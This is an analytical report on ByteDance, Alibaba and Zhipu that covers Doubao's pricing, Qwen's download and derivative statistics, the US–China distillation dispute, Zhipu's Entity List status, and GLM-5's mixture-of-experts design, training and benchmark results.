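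Outside businesses don't seem to account for most of the rest in 2025. Companies and developers used 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds that year, and Volcano Engine had 49.5% of this market, or about 960 trillion. Doubao's models processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more later. Even at the March rate, they would have processed about 4,600 trillion over the year. If the public cloud figure covers all of Volcano Engine's outside customers, those customers used at most about a fifth of Doubao's tokens, and ByteDance's own apps and staff used the remainder. The outside share may have changed in 2026 as more companies began to use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and need far more tokens than a chat.

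Volcano Engine's share of revenue is smaller than its share of tokens. In the first half of 2025 it had 37.5% of revenue in the Chinese market for renting out models, a market worth only 1.29 billion yuan. The two shares cover different periods, but low prices probably explain part of the gap. In late 2025 ByteDance charged 2.6 yuan (37 cents) per million tokens for its basic model, compared with about 42 cents at DeepSeek, itself known for low prices.

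Gordon noted in April 2026 that ByteDance, unlike Alibaba, had kept its models largely proprietary and relied on product design to win users. The reasons are probably commercial. If ByteDance published the weights of Doubao 2.1 Pro, other cloud companies could run the model and undercut Volcano Engine's prices. ByteDance also has less need for outside developers to spread its models, because it can reach the public through Douyin. It has released some less advanced models openly, including the 36-billion-parameter language model Seed-OSS in August 2025.

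ByteDance also benefits from other companies' open models. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reports that in November ByteDance added models from Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Zhipu and DeepSeek to its office assistant, alongside its own. All three companies have released leading models as open weights. Rivals can't do the same with ByteDance's best models unless ByteDance agrees to supply them. The drawback is that ByteDance has little of the influence among outside developers for which TIME chose Alibaba.

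### Charging for the assistant

On 24 June 2026 ByteDance introduced paid versions of Doubao at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, or roughly $10 to $74. Students can get the cheapest for 38 yuan. ChatGPT Plus costs about 135 yuan. Doubao subscribers get Doubao 2.1 Pro and a larger allowance for "office task mode", in which the assistant works as an agent. It can sort the files on a user's computer, or build a spreadsheet and send it out every Monday.

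ByteDance promised not to reduce the free version. DoNews defended this as good business, because a large free audience helps the company see where its models fail and improve them. Huxiu doubted that the paid version suited Doubao's audience, because students and retired people have little need for office tools, and professionals who need them often consider other products better. Huxiu also cited 48.3 yuan as the average monthly price Chinese users would accept, well below the cheapest regular plan. It concluded that consumer subscriptions were a trial and that ByteDance would earn its AI income mainly from businesses.

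The first results from the office market support Huxiu's view. On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, which combines the assistant with its workplace app Lark. Three months later, the product had over 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses, according to company figures in Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a full year. That is about 5.5 million yuan a day, more than five times what the whole Doubao app earned before it had a paid version, but only about 0.2% of the $155 billion in yearly ByteDance revenue that Gordon cited in 2025.

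ByteDance's office tool, Doubao Work, had 19.3 million monthly users in October, behind Alibaba's Qwen office tool with 46.7 million and Tencent's WorkBuddy with 36.7 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Tencent put WorkBuddy's annualized revenue at more than $500 million. Douyin is probably less useful for selling office software than for attracting chatbot users, and Alibaba and Tencent have large workplace and messaging apps.

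### Seedance 2.0 and the copyright dispute

In late 2025 the analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that ByteDance's strength was in images and video, not in text. Seedance 2.0, the video-generation model ByteDance launched in February 2026, supported her view. Viewers praised its clips as lifelike and cinematic. It also increased demand in China for AI-generated short dramas, series with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. Gordon put the cost of making one with AI at around 100,000 yuan ($14,600), about a tenth of the usual cost. ByteDance profits from this trend both by selling the video model and through Hongguo, its short-drama app, which overtook Doubao in September with 430 million users.

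Users had made videos with recognizable characters and other copyrighted material, some of it belonging to Disney, and Hollywood objected to how easy the product made this. In February Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, announced that ByteDance had responded by temporarily suspending two functions, one that let users supply a real person's face as a reference and one that generated recognizable copyrighted content. On 16 March ByteDance halted the model's worldwide release while it strengthened its safeguards against infringement.

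These measures dealt with Seedance's output. They would not settle a complaint about ByteDance's training data, because a model that does not generate a famous character may still have been trained on films featuring that character. Output safeguards are also hard to make complete, since a user can get around a filter on a character's name by describing the character's costume and face.

The dispute delayed the release abroad, but ByteDance kept developing and selling the model. By 2 April it had opened Seedance 2.0 to business customers for public testing. In June it presented Seedance 2.5, which can make clips of up to 30 seconds and use up to 50 reference files. It planned to release this version in early July. A longer delay would have been risky because competitors were close behind, and by April some analysts already rated Alibaba's HappyHorse above Seedance.

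### Use inside and outside China

TIME chose ByteDance for the reach of its Doubao assistant, whose users are overwhelmingly in China. AFP described Doubao as one of the world's largest processors of AI queries, alongside OpenAI and Google, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ranked it fourth on its list of AI products. China is large enough for an assistant to reach such positions with few users elsewhere. Doubao's influence is global in scale because it affects hundreds of millions of people, but it does not extend to most countries.

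ByteDance offers Doubao abroad under the name Dola. Dola's downloads nearly doubled from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, but a small app can double its downloads far more easily than a large one. Almost $40 billion of ByteDance's $155 billion in revenue came from outside China, but this isn't good evidence of Dola's popularity abroad either, because most of it probably came from TikTok, which has 1.5 billion monthly users.

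In principle, ByteDance should be able to use TikTok to repeat abroad what it did with Douyin. It has added generative AI to TikTok and to its video editor CapCut, so some people outside China use ByteDance's models without opening a chatbot. An assistant is harder to export, and *All-in on AI*, The Business Picture's reprint of the AFP story, quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester who expected worries about data and geopolitics like those TikTok has faced. A QuestMobile analyst added that TikTok had entered an untapped market, whereas Western AI companies already know their local rules and users. ByteDance may also have less freedom to promote an assistant through TikTok in the United States, because the deal Gordon described in December 2025 would leave it with under 20% of the app's American business.

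## Alibaba: spreading Qwen models that anyone can download

Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026. Its AI has spread abroad more easily than ByteDance's because a developer in Brazil or Kenya can build on a Qwen model without becoming an Alibaba customer. That also makes Qwen's influence hard to turn into income and hard to measure, since Alibaba can't see most of what people do with the models.

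### From a release to a cloud customer

Alibaba publishes the weights of new models on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, its own model-sharing site. Qwen's GitHub page recommends ModelScope to people who can't reach Hugging Face. Many Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them, subject to conditions such as keeping the license notice. Such terms are normal among Chinese developers. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of a Chinese trade promotion body, gives figures from Hugging Face's August report. Of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT license. None prohibited commercial use.

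Rokid, a maker of smart glasses, uses Qwen as these licenses allow, according to *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*. Wearers can ask what product the camera is pointing at, get directions or draft a message. Rokid hosts its own version of Qwen, which it has fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. To fine-tune a model, a company typically collects examples of what its users ask, together with good answers, and trains the downloaded model on them. It can change all of the model's weights or, with less computing, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the originals. It then runs the result on servers of its choice. Alibaba earns money from this only if the company rents those servers from Alibaba Cloud.

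Gordon reported in April that Meta had used Qwen to help train its Muse Spark model, which probably means that Meta used Qwen's answers as training data. Meta's engineers would have needed to download Qwen once, ask it many questions on their own servers, discard the poor answers and train Muse Spark on the rest. Hugging Face might have recorded a single download and no derivative model, and Alibaba would have earned nothing. But Meta's use of Qwen is better evidence of influence than thousands of ordinary downloads, because Meta makes competing models and could have used its own.

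TIME named Airbnb and Pinterest as users of Qwen. The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025) reported that Nvidia, the AI search company Perplexity and Stanford University also use Qwen "in some of their work". Alibaba has also announced collaborations with the software company SAP and the carmaker BMW. These examples show that large Western organizations are willing to use a Chinese model, but not how much they rely on it, since a company could use Qwen for one narrow task and a closed American model for everything else.

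Alibaba hopes that this use will eventually help its cloud business. According to Fortune's company profile *Alibaba Group Holding*, developers who learn to work with Qwen will probably become customers of Alibaba's cloud. The wide range of model sizes should help. The technology analysis firm theCUBE Research pointed out that a developer can start with a small model on a local machine and move to a large hosted one without leaving the Qwen family. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, which Rai considered an advantage over many rivals.

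The weak point in this plan is the Apache 2.0 license, which allows any other cloud company to rent out Qwen and keep the money, so Alibaba still has to attract Qwen users to its own cloud through price or convenience. But Alibaba's cloud can also profit from models that Alibaba did not make. Moonshot AI reportedly used 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to TNW's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*.

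### What a download count includes

TIME called Qwen "the world's most popular open-source model family" and cited more than 1 billion downloads. According to Alibaba, Qwen had passed that number on Hugging Face alone by 21 January 2026, three months before the list.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Suppose a software team tests its product 40 times a day and downloads a small Qwen model each time. Over 250 working days, the team would add 10,000 downloads, even if nobody used the model. A bank would add only one download if it downloaded Qwen once and used it to answer a million customers.

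*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a case of such inflation. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M as part of its testing, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else. Some users also inflate download counts on purpose, by downloading a model repeatedly to make it look more popular, according to AI World, a site that publishes statistics on AI.

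Automated downloads favor small models, which load quickly and take little compute to test with, and Alibaba publishes many of them. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in total, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. One Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters had reached 206.8 million downloads by late May. Qwen would probably still lead without the automated traffic, but by less.

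Other gaps in the count lower Qwen's total. Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from ModelScope, which many Chinese developers use. They also leave out use through cloud companies, which often serve thousands of customers from their own copy of a model. Lambert and Brand still thought that the available measures of use correlated strongly with Hugging Face's downloads.

In August Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai wrote that these downloads all came in the previous six months, while CCPIT described them as a cumulative total across all platforms. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* questioned the number because Hugging Face had recorded only 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. It concluded that Qwen's lead was real but smaller than Alibaba had said.

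The two figures probably cover different periods. Alibaba had counted about a billion downloads by 21 January, and Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for 2026. Allowing for three weeks of overlap, these add up to close to 3 billion. Alibaba's claim therefore looks right as a lifetime total, and Rai's "six months" looks like a misunderstanding. But the sum implies few additional downloads from ModelScope, even though eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reported that Alibaba's total covered both sites.

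The sum also implies that people and programs downloaded Qwen about twice as many times in roughly the first seven months of 2026 as in all earlier years combined. The number of people working with Qwen is unlikely to have grown that fast. Automated testing probably explains part of the increase, and AI coding agents, which now fetch models from Hugging Face themselves, may explain some of it too.

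### What independent studies found

Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out other kinds of models, such as image generators. They removed unexplained spikes from the older data and, from mid-2025, recorded the totals themselves every day. By their count, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 and had nearly twice as many downloads by March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, or 56% of the total, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the Chinese total had been 97 million.

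Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's internal logs, so they could clean the data more thoroughly. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. To exclude old models that software keeps loading, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Their study covered 851,000 models of all kinds. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

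Qwen does less well by this method, with 4.6% of downloads compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up that became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. The result probably understates Qwen's position, because the study listed repackaged models under whoever repackaged them. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, and some of its files were versions of Qwen. The study also ended in August 2025, and about two-thirds of the Qwen downloads that Lambert and Brand counted by March 2026 came after that.

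| Measure | Period | Result | Main weakness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads of language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen 942 million, Llama 476 million | Includes many automated and repeat downloads | Lambert and Brand |
| One download per user per day, models under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | DeepSeek 9.6%, Qwen 4.6% | Ends before most of Qwen's growth | Longpre and colleagues |
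| New derivative models | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | Many derivatives have few users | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | One marketplace, and only its top ten models | Lambert and Brand |

The Chinese share depends heavily on the counting method. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* took its figures from the same research project as the 17.1% but reported 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The project's public dashboard includes repeat downloads by the same user, which probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two counts may also credit repackaged models differently. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year. China is ahead of the United States in all of these counts, so that finding is fairly safe, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

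OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use models from many companies, measures use more directly because it counts tokens. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi were the top two there in January. But OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data only for each month's ten most used open-weight models, which disadvantages a family like Qwen, whose users are spread over many models. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its customers are not typical and tend to go there for models they can't easily get elsewhere.

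DeepSeek is also ahead among very large models, with 47% of downloads of those with more than 250 billion parameters. Qwen had 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion. A developer who needs a small model to adapt is therefore likely to choose Qwen, while one who wants to rent the most capable open-weight model had more reason to choose DeepSeek, at least until early 2026. TIME's phrase is true if "popular" means downloaded or built upon, but doubtful if the word means used for the most work.

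### Counting derivative models

TIME's figure of more than 200,000 derivative models is the looser of two counts. In March, Hugging Face found more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the larger figure may include models only distantly related to Qwen. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. Even Hugging Face's count was 2.6 times Meta's total and well above Google's 82,506.

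Most of these derivatives are adapters, which need much less computing power to make than full fine-tunes. An undated Hugging Face table lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320, or 70%, are adapters and 28,908 are full fine-tunes. Google's models have more full fine-tunes, at 32,433, so Qwen's lead comes from adapters. Some of the other derivatives are the same model in a different file format, so that it runs on an ordinary computer.

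Few of them probably have many users. About 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. The count treats an abandoned student project the same as a model that runs a company's customer service, and it leaves out models that companies never upload.

Lambert and Brand used a stricter definition. They counted a derivative only if its maker had named a tracked model as its base and it had more than five downloads, and they excluded most copies that only changed a model's format. Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The download threshold was low, but it applied to every company, so it can't easily explain such a large shift in their shares.

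The growth has also been steady. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's finding that developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. If excitement about new releases were the main cause, the daily count should have jumped after each launch and then dropped. Derivatives are the best support for TIME's choice of Alibaba, because making one takes some deliberate effort, unlike downloading a model.

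### Closed models and the rest of the business

Alibaba was already becoming less open when TIME praised its openness. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that the company released three closed models within three days in early April, including Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media. Newer versions of its image and video models were available on a commercial platform but not on Hugging Face. TIME seems to have known about this strategy, since Alibaba says the magazine noted that the company was offering hosted models to business customers.

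Giving models away had become expensive. Alibaba's capital expenditure of 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) in 2025 contributed to a 66% fall in its net income, and a price war in China limited what it could charge for access to its models. DeepSeek, for example, made a 75% discount permanent. In March 2026 Alibaba combined five AI units, including its research laboratory and the Qwen business, into a group called Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming). Wu described the group's purpose as "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". The name fits a company that wants to earn more from its models than downloads can bring in, because Alibaba can charge for tokens only when people use the models on its own servers.

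Alibaba unveiled its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 2 August and released the weights within a week, the first time it had done so for its top "Max" tier, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported. The downloadable version handles only text, while the hosted one also understands images. The weights come under Alibaba's own license, not Apache 2.0, and TNW reported that the biggest commercial users would have to sign a contract and pay. This won't affect most developers, but it will affect companies that could otherwise have sold Qwen3.8-Max in competition with Alibaba Cloud.

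The size of the model also helps protect Alibaba's cloud sales. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2,400 gigabytes of memory just to load, or 30 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Few companies own such a system, and most would find it easier to pay Alibaba or another cloud provider. Alibaba also released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. At half a byte each, its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

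Alibaba wants to run more of this business on chips it designs itself. On 8 April it presented a data center that uses only its Zhenwu chips. Gordon wrote that Chinese chips were improving but remained far behind American ones in performance and in the share of manufactured chips that work. Alibaba's chips are mainly a way to keep selling computing power if American export controls tighten. Alibaba also competes directly with ByteDance through its Qwen assistant and office tool.

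None of this changed TIME's view of the company. In August the magazine put Wu on the cover of its TIME100 AI issue. TMTPost's *阿里吴泳铭入选《时代》AI百大人物，成登上封面唯一中国企业家* (2026) described him as the only Chinese business leader on the cover. It quoted TIME as saying that Alibaba was completing its most important transformation by becoming the world leader in open-source AI.

### The dispute over distillation

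On 23 April 2026, four days before TIME's list came out, the White House accused China of stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. The accusation was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memo that foreign groups used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. He wrote that they also extracted proprietary information by jailbreaking, which means using prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions (ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes the passage). According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the charge seemed to rest on the suspicions of American AI companies.

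China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged the United States to stop "technological coercion". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the accusation as part of a longer American campaign about stolen technology and predicted that it would lead to export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. The analysis also cited a Reuters report that the State Department had ordered its diplomats to raise the issue around the world.

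American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the meeting, citing people familiar with it. The Americans warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but committed to nothing specific. In September, three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

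The Reuters investigation, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, also provides the most detailed public evidence. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers, not Alibaba, made this derivative, and anyone with access to both models could have done the same.

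For an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write training examples in foreign languages. They improved and graded the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies with too few chips because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it in training. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

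The Alibaba paper shows that the company trained some Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. Distillation itself is not illegal, but Alibaba may have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict, with some exceptions, the use of its outputs to develop competing models. The published papers contain no evidence of fake accounts or jailbreaking, the more serious part of the American accusation, and researchers hiding a campaign would probably not have described their method in public. But the papers do not clear Alibaba, since a company that used fake accounts would not write a paper about it.

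The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Only the developers could settle the question, by training the same model with and without the American answers. The documents are more consistent with the second view, because they describe researchers using American answers to teach particular skills, such as other languages or planning, rather than to build a whole model. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

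The Chinese government's role is also less clear than the White House's wording suggests. Official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distill American models. A factory could follow this policy by distilling a large Qwen model into a small one for checking parts, without involving an American company.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that also build products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, an American coding company, based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and later admitted that it should have disclosed this. If Meta trained Muse Spark on Qwen's answers, it used distillation, the technique that Washington objects to. However, the Apache 2.0 license does not forbid training another model on Qwen's answers,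 whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this practice in their terms. Americans can reasonably object to a breach of those terms, but not to distillation as such.

### The military-linked listing and threats to access

In June 2026 the US government added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others to a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. This was separate from the accusations about distillation. The list is most likely the Defense Department's, which limits the department's purchases but does not prevent American companies from downloading Qwen. The listing could still make those companies more cautious, especially if they sell to the military.

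Lin Jian, the foreign ministry spokesperson who had answered the question about TIME's list a month earlier, responded on 9 June. He accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and keeping discriminatory lists, and said China would take the necessary measures to defend its companies. In his reply, as given in GMT8 Press' *The U.S. includes Alibaba, BYD, and others in the "military-related" list* (2026), he talked about American policy in general and did not address whether Alibaba has ties to the military.

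A ban on Chinese models would affect Qwen much more. DW reported that President Trump threatened in July to block American access to them after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against open-weight models. American companies already have copies of Qwen on their own servers, often modified and renamed, and these would keep working even if Hugging Face removed the originals. But a ban could stop large companies from openly using Qwen in their products and discourage them from adopting new versions.

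The Chinese government could also restrict foreign access to Qwen. TNW reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign use of the country's best models. TNW thought this was a bigger danger to Qwen's popularity than American competition. Foreign developers could keep the models they have downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. Hugging Face found that interest in an open-weight model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so Alibaba depends on frequent new releases to keep foreign developers.

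## Zhipu: a listed start-up building GLM models for Chinese chips

Zhipu gives models away much as Alibaba does, but it has no shopping business to pay for them. It depends on investors and on selling access to the models. The company is called Zhipu in China, Z.ai abroad and Knowledge Atlas on the Hong Kong stock exchange. TIME chose Zhipu for the performance of its GLM-5 model and for its work with Chinese chips.

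### From Tsinghua to the stock exchange

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The founders first built AMiner, a platform for scientific and technical information, and later developed the GLM models, as 宋 wrote in the trade newspaper China Electronics News. By July 2025 the company had raised more than 16 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) and was valued at about 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion). Its investors included Alibaba and Tencent, although both develop competing models.

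Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. They opened at HK$120, which valued the company at HK$52.8 billion ($6.8 billion). TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026), a profile of Zhipu's chief executive, reported that the listing raised $558 million and described Zhipu as the first of China's "AI tigers", a nickname for the country's leading AI start-ups, to go public.

Less than four months later, Zhipu was worth about seven times as much. The price change AASTOCKS showed beside the news of TIME's list implies a share price of about HK$868. If the number of shares had not changed since January, the company was worth about HK$382 billion ($49 billion). Morgan Stanley had forecast $1 billion in annual recurring revenue for leading models. Even if Zhipu reached that amount, its value in April would be about 49 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if investors expected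 very fast growth.

In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion more, nine times as much as in its listing. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that about $2 billion of this came from a share placement, a sale of shares to selected investors. Zhipu was probably still spending far more than it earned, since it would hardly need so much outside money if its sales could pay for its next models. Its chief executive, Zhang, said on a podcast before the listing that he would rather achieve artificial general intelligence than make a lot of money, and that he "wouldn't even have to think about it".

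### What the Entity List forbids

On 16 January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List. It accused them of advancing China's military modernization through their AI research (Federal Register, 2025). It named no military project or customer, and did not have to, because the legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts, or might act, against American security or foreign policy interests.

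Anyone supplying Zhipu with an item covered by US export rules now needs a license, which officials presume they will refuse. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. For example, a dealer in Shanghai who already owned restricted Nvidia chips would need a license to pass them on to Zhipu. Zhipu will also find it hard to get off the list, because the committee of government departments that controls it can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

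The US government has blacklisted Zhipu, but the rule does not stop Americans from using its models. When Zhipu released GLM-5, it thanked 21 companies that offered the model to their own customers. These included Amazon (through its Bedrock service) and Google (through Google Cloud's Vertex AI), two of the American companies on TIME's list.

Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. The measure did not stop Zhipu, which released a model twice as large about a year later. But Zhipu does not make its own chips, so its claim to have all the core technology was too strong. The blacklisting gave it a good reason to make its models work on chips that American officials could not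 withhold.

### How GLM-5 works

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token, according to *GLM-5*, a technical report from Zhipu and Tsinghua (GLM-5 Team, 2026). The earlier GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. GLM-5 has 80 layers, and most of them contain 256 small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. Each of these layers also has a router, itself a small network, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer. The same word may go to different experts in different contexts, such as "return" in a computer program and in a love letter.

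This design saves computation but not memory. GLM-5 does about a nineteenth of the calculation per token that it would if it used every parameter. But the next token may need any of the experts, so the whole model has to stay loaded in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes 744 gigabytes.

GLM-5 also needs less computation to process long texts. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Zhipu adopted a method from its rival DeepSeek that first picks out the 2,048 earlier tokens most likely to matter and compares the new token only with those. In a text of 200,000 tokens, that is about 1% of the total. Picking the tokens also takes computation, and the team says the method reduces this part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 overall. Zhipu could use the method because DeepSeek had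 published it.

### Training for coding and agent work

Zhipu first trained GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens of text, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. In a second stage of about 1.5 trillion tokens, it gradually lengthened the texts until the model could handle 200,000 tokens at once. This stage included about 10 million problem reports from software projects, each paired with the related code changes. The longer texts and paired reports both prepared the model to fix bugs, which often requires reading many files together.

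Zhipu then trained GLM-5 on examples of good answers, including records of agents at work. When an agent in these records made a mistake and recovered, the team kept the mistake in the text but did not train the model to reproduce it, so that the model could learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

The next stages used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training process adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Zhipu started with mathematics, science and code, went on to agent tasks, and finished with general conversation. For the agent stage, it built more than 10,000 tasks from real software projects in nine programming languages. In a typical task, the model receives a bug report and a runnable copy of the program. It searches the files, edits the code and runs it. Automated tests then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has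 broken.

The model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose it tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average, so training makes its steps more likely. Each failure is 0.25 below, so training makes its steps somewhat less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task, so Zhipu needed tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

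Some attempts take much longer than others, and chips sit idle if they have to wait for the slowest one. Zhipu therefore used one group of chips to make attempts and another to update the model, and periodically sent the updated parameters back to the first group. A long attempt may then begin with one version of the model and end with another, so the team discarded attempts that had become too outdated.

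Learning one skill can weaken another, so Zhipu finished training GLM-5 with a form of distillation in which earlier versions of the model served as teachers for the final one. This differs from the practice Washington objects to, because the teachers were Zhipu's own models. At an earlier point, Zhipu did use American models to help select mathematics and science problems. It chose problems that its older GLM-4.7 rarely solved but that "stronger teacher models" such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Although "teacher" is a term from distillation, the team described using these models only to judge which problems were solvable, not to supply answers for training.

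### The results behind TIME's comparison

TIME said that GLM-5 sometimes beat Gemini 3 Pro and came close to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This claim most likely comes from Zhipu, since the GLM-5 Team reached nearly the same conclusion using the same three American models. Zhipu itself ran most of the tests on GLM-5, but outside groups ran some.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Who tested GLM-5 |
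|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix known bugs in real software | 77.8% | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.0% | Zhipu |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same, in more programming languages | 73.3% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 72.0% | Zhipu |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out tasks by typing computer commands | 56.2% | 54.2% | 59.3% | 54.0% | Zhipu |
| BrowseComp, with help managing long searches | Find obscure facts on the web | 75.9% | 59.2% | 57.8% | 65.8% | Zhipu |
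| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 86.0% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 92.4% | Zhipu |
| GDPval-AA | Do professional work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1,409 | 1,201 | 1,400 | 1,462 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 | Fix newly collected bugs | 42.1% | 46.7% | 43.8% | 51.7% | SWE-rebench |

The first three tests support TIME's wording. GLM-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on all of them and came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.5. However, Zhipu wrote instructions specifically for GLM-5 on the two SWE-bench tests. This is common, but it could add a point or two to GLM-5's scores, and GLM-5 led Gemini by only 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

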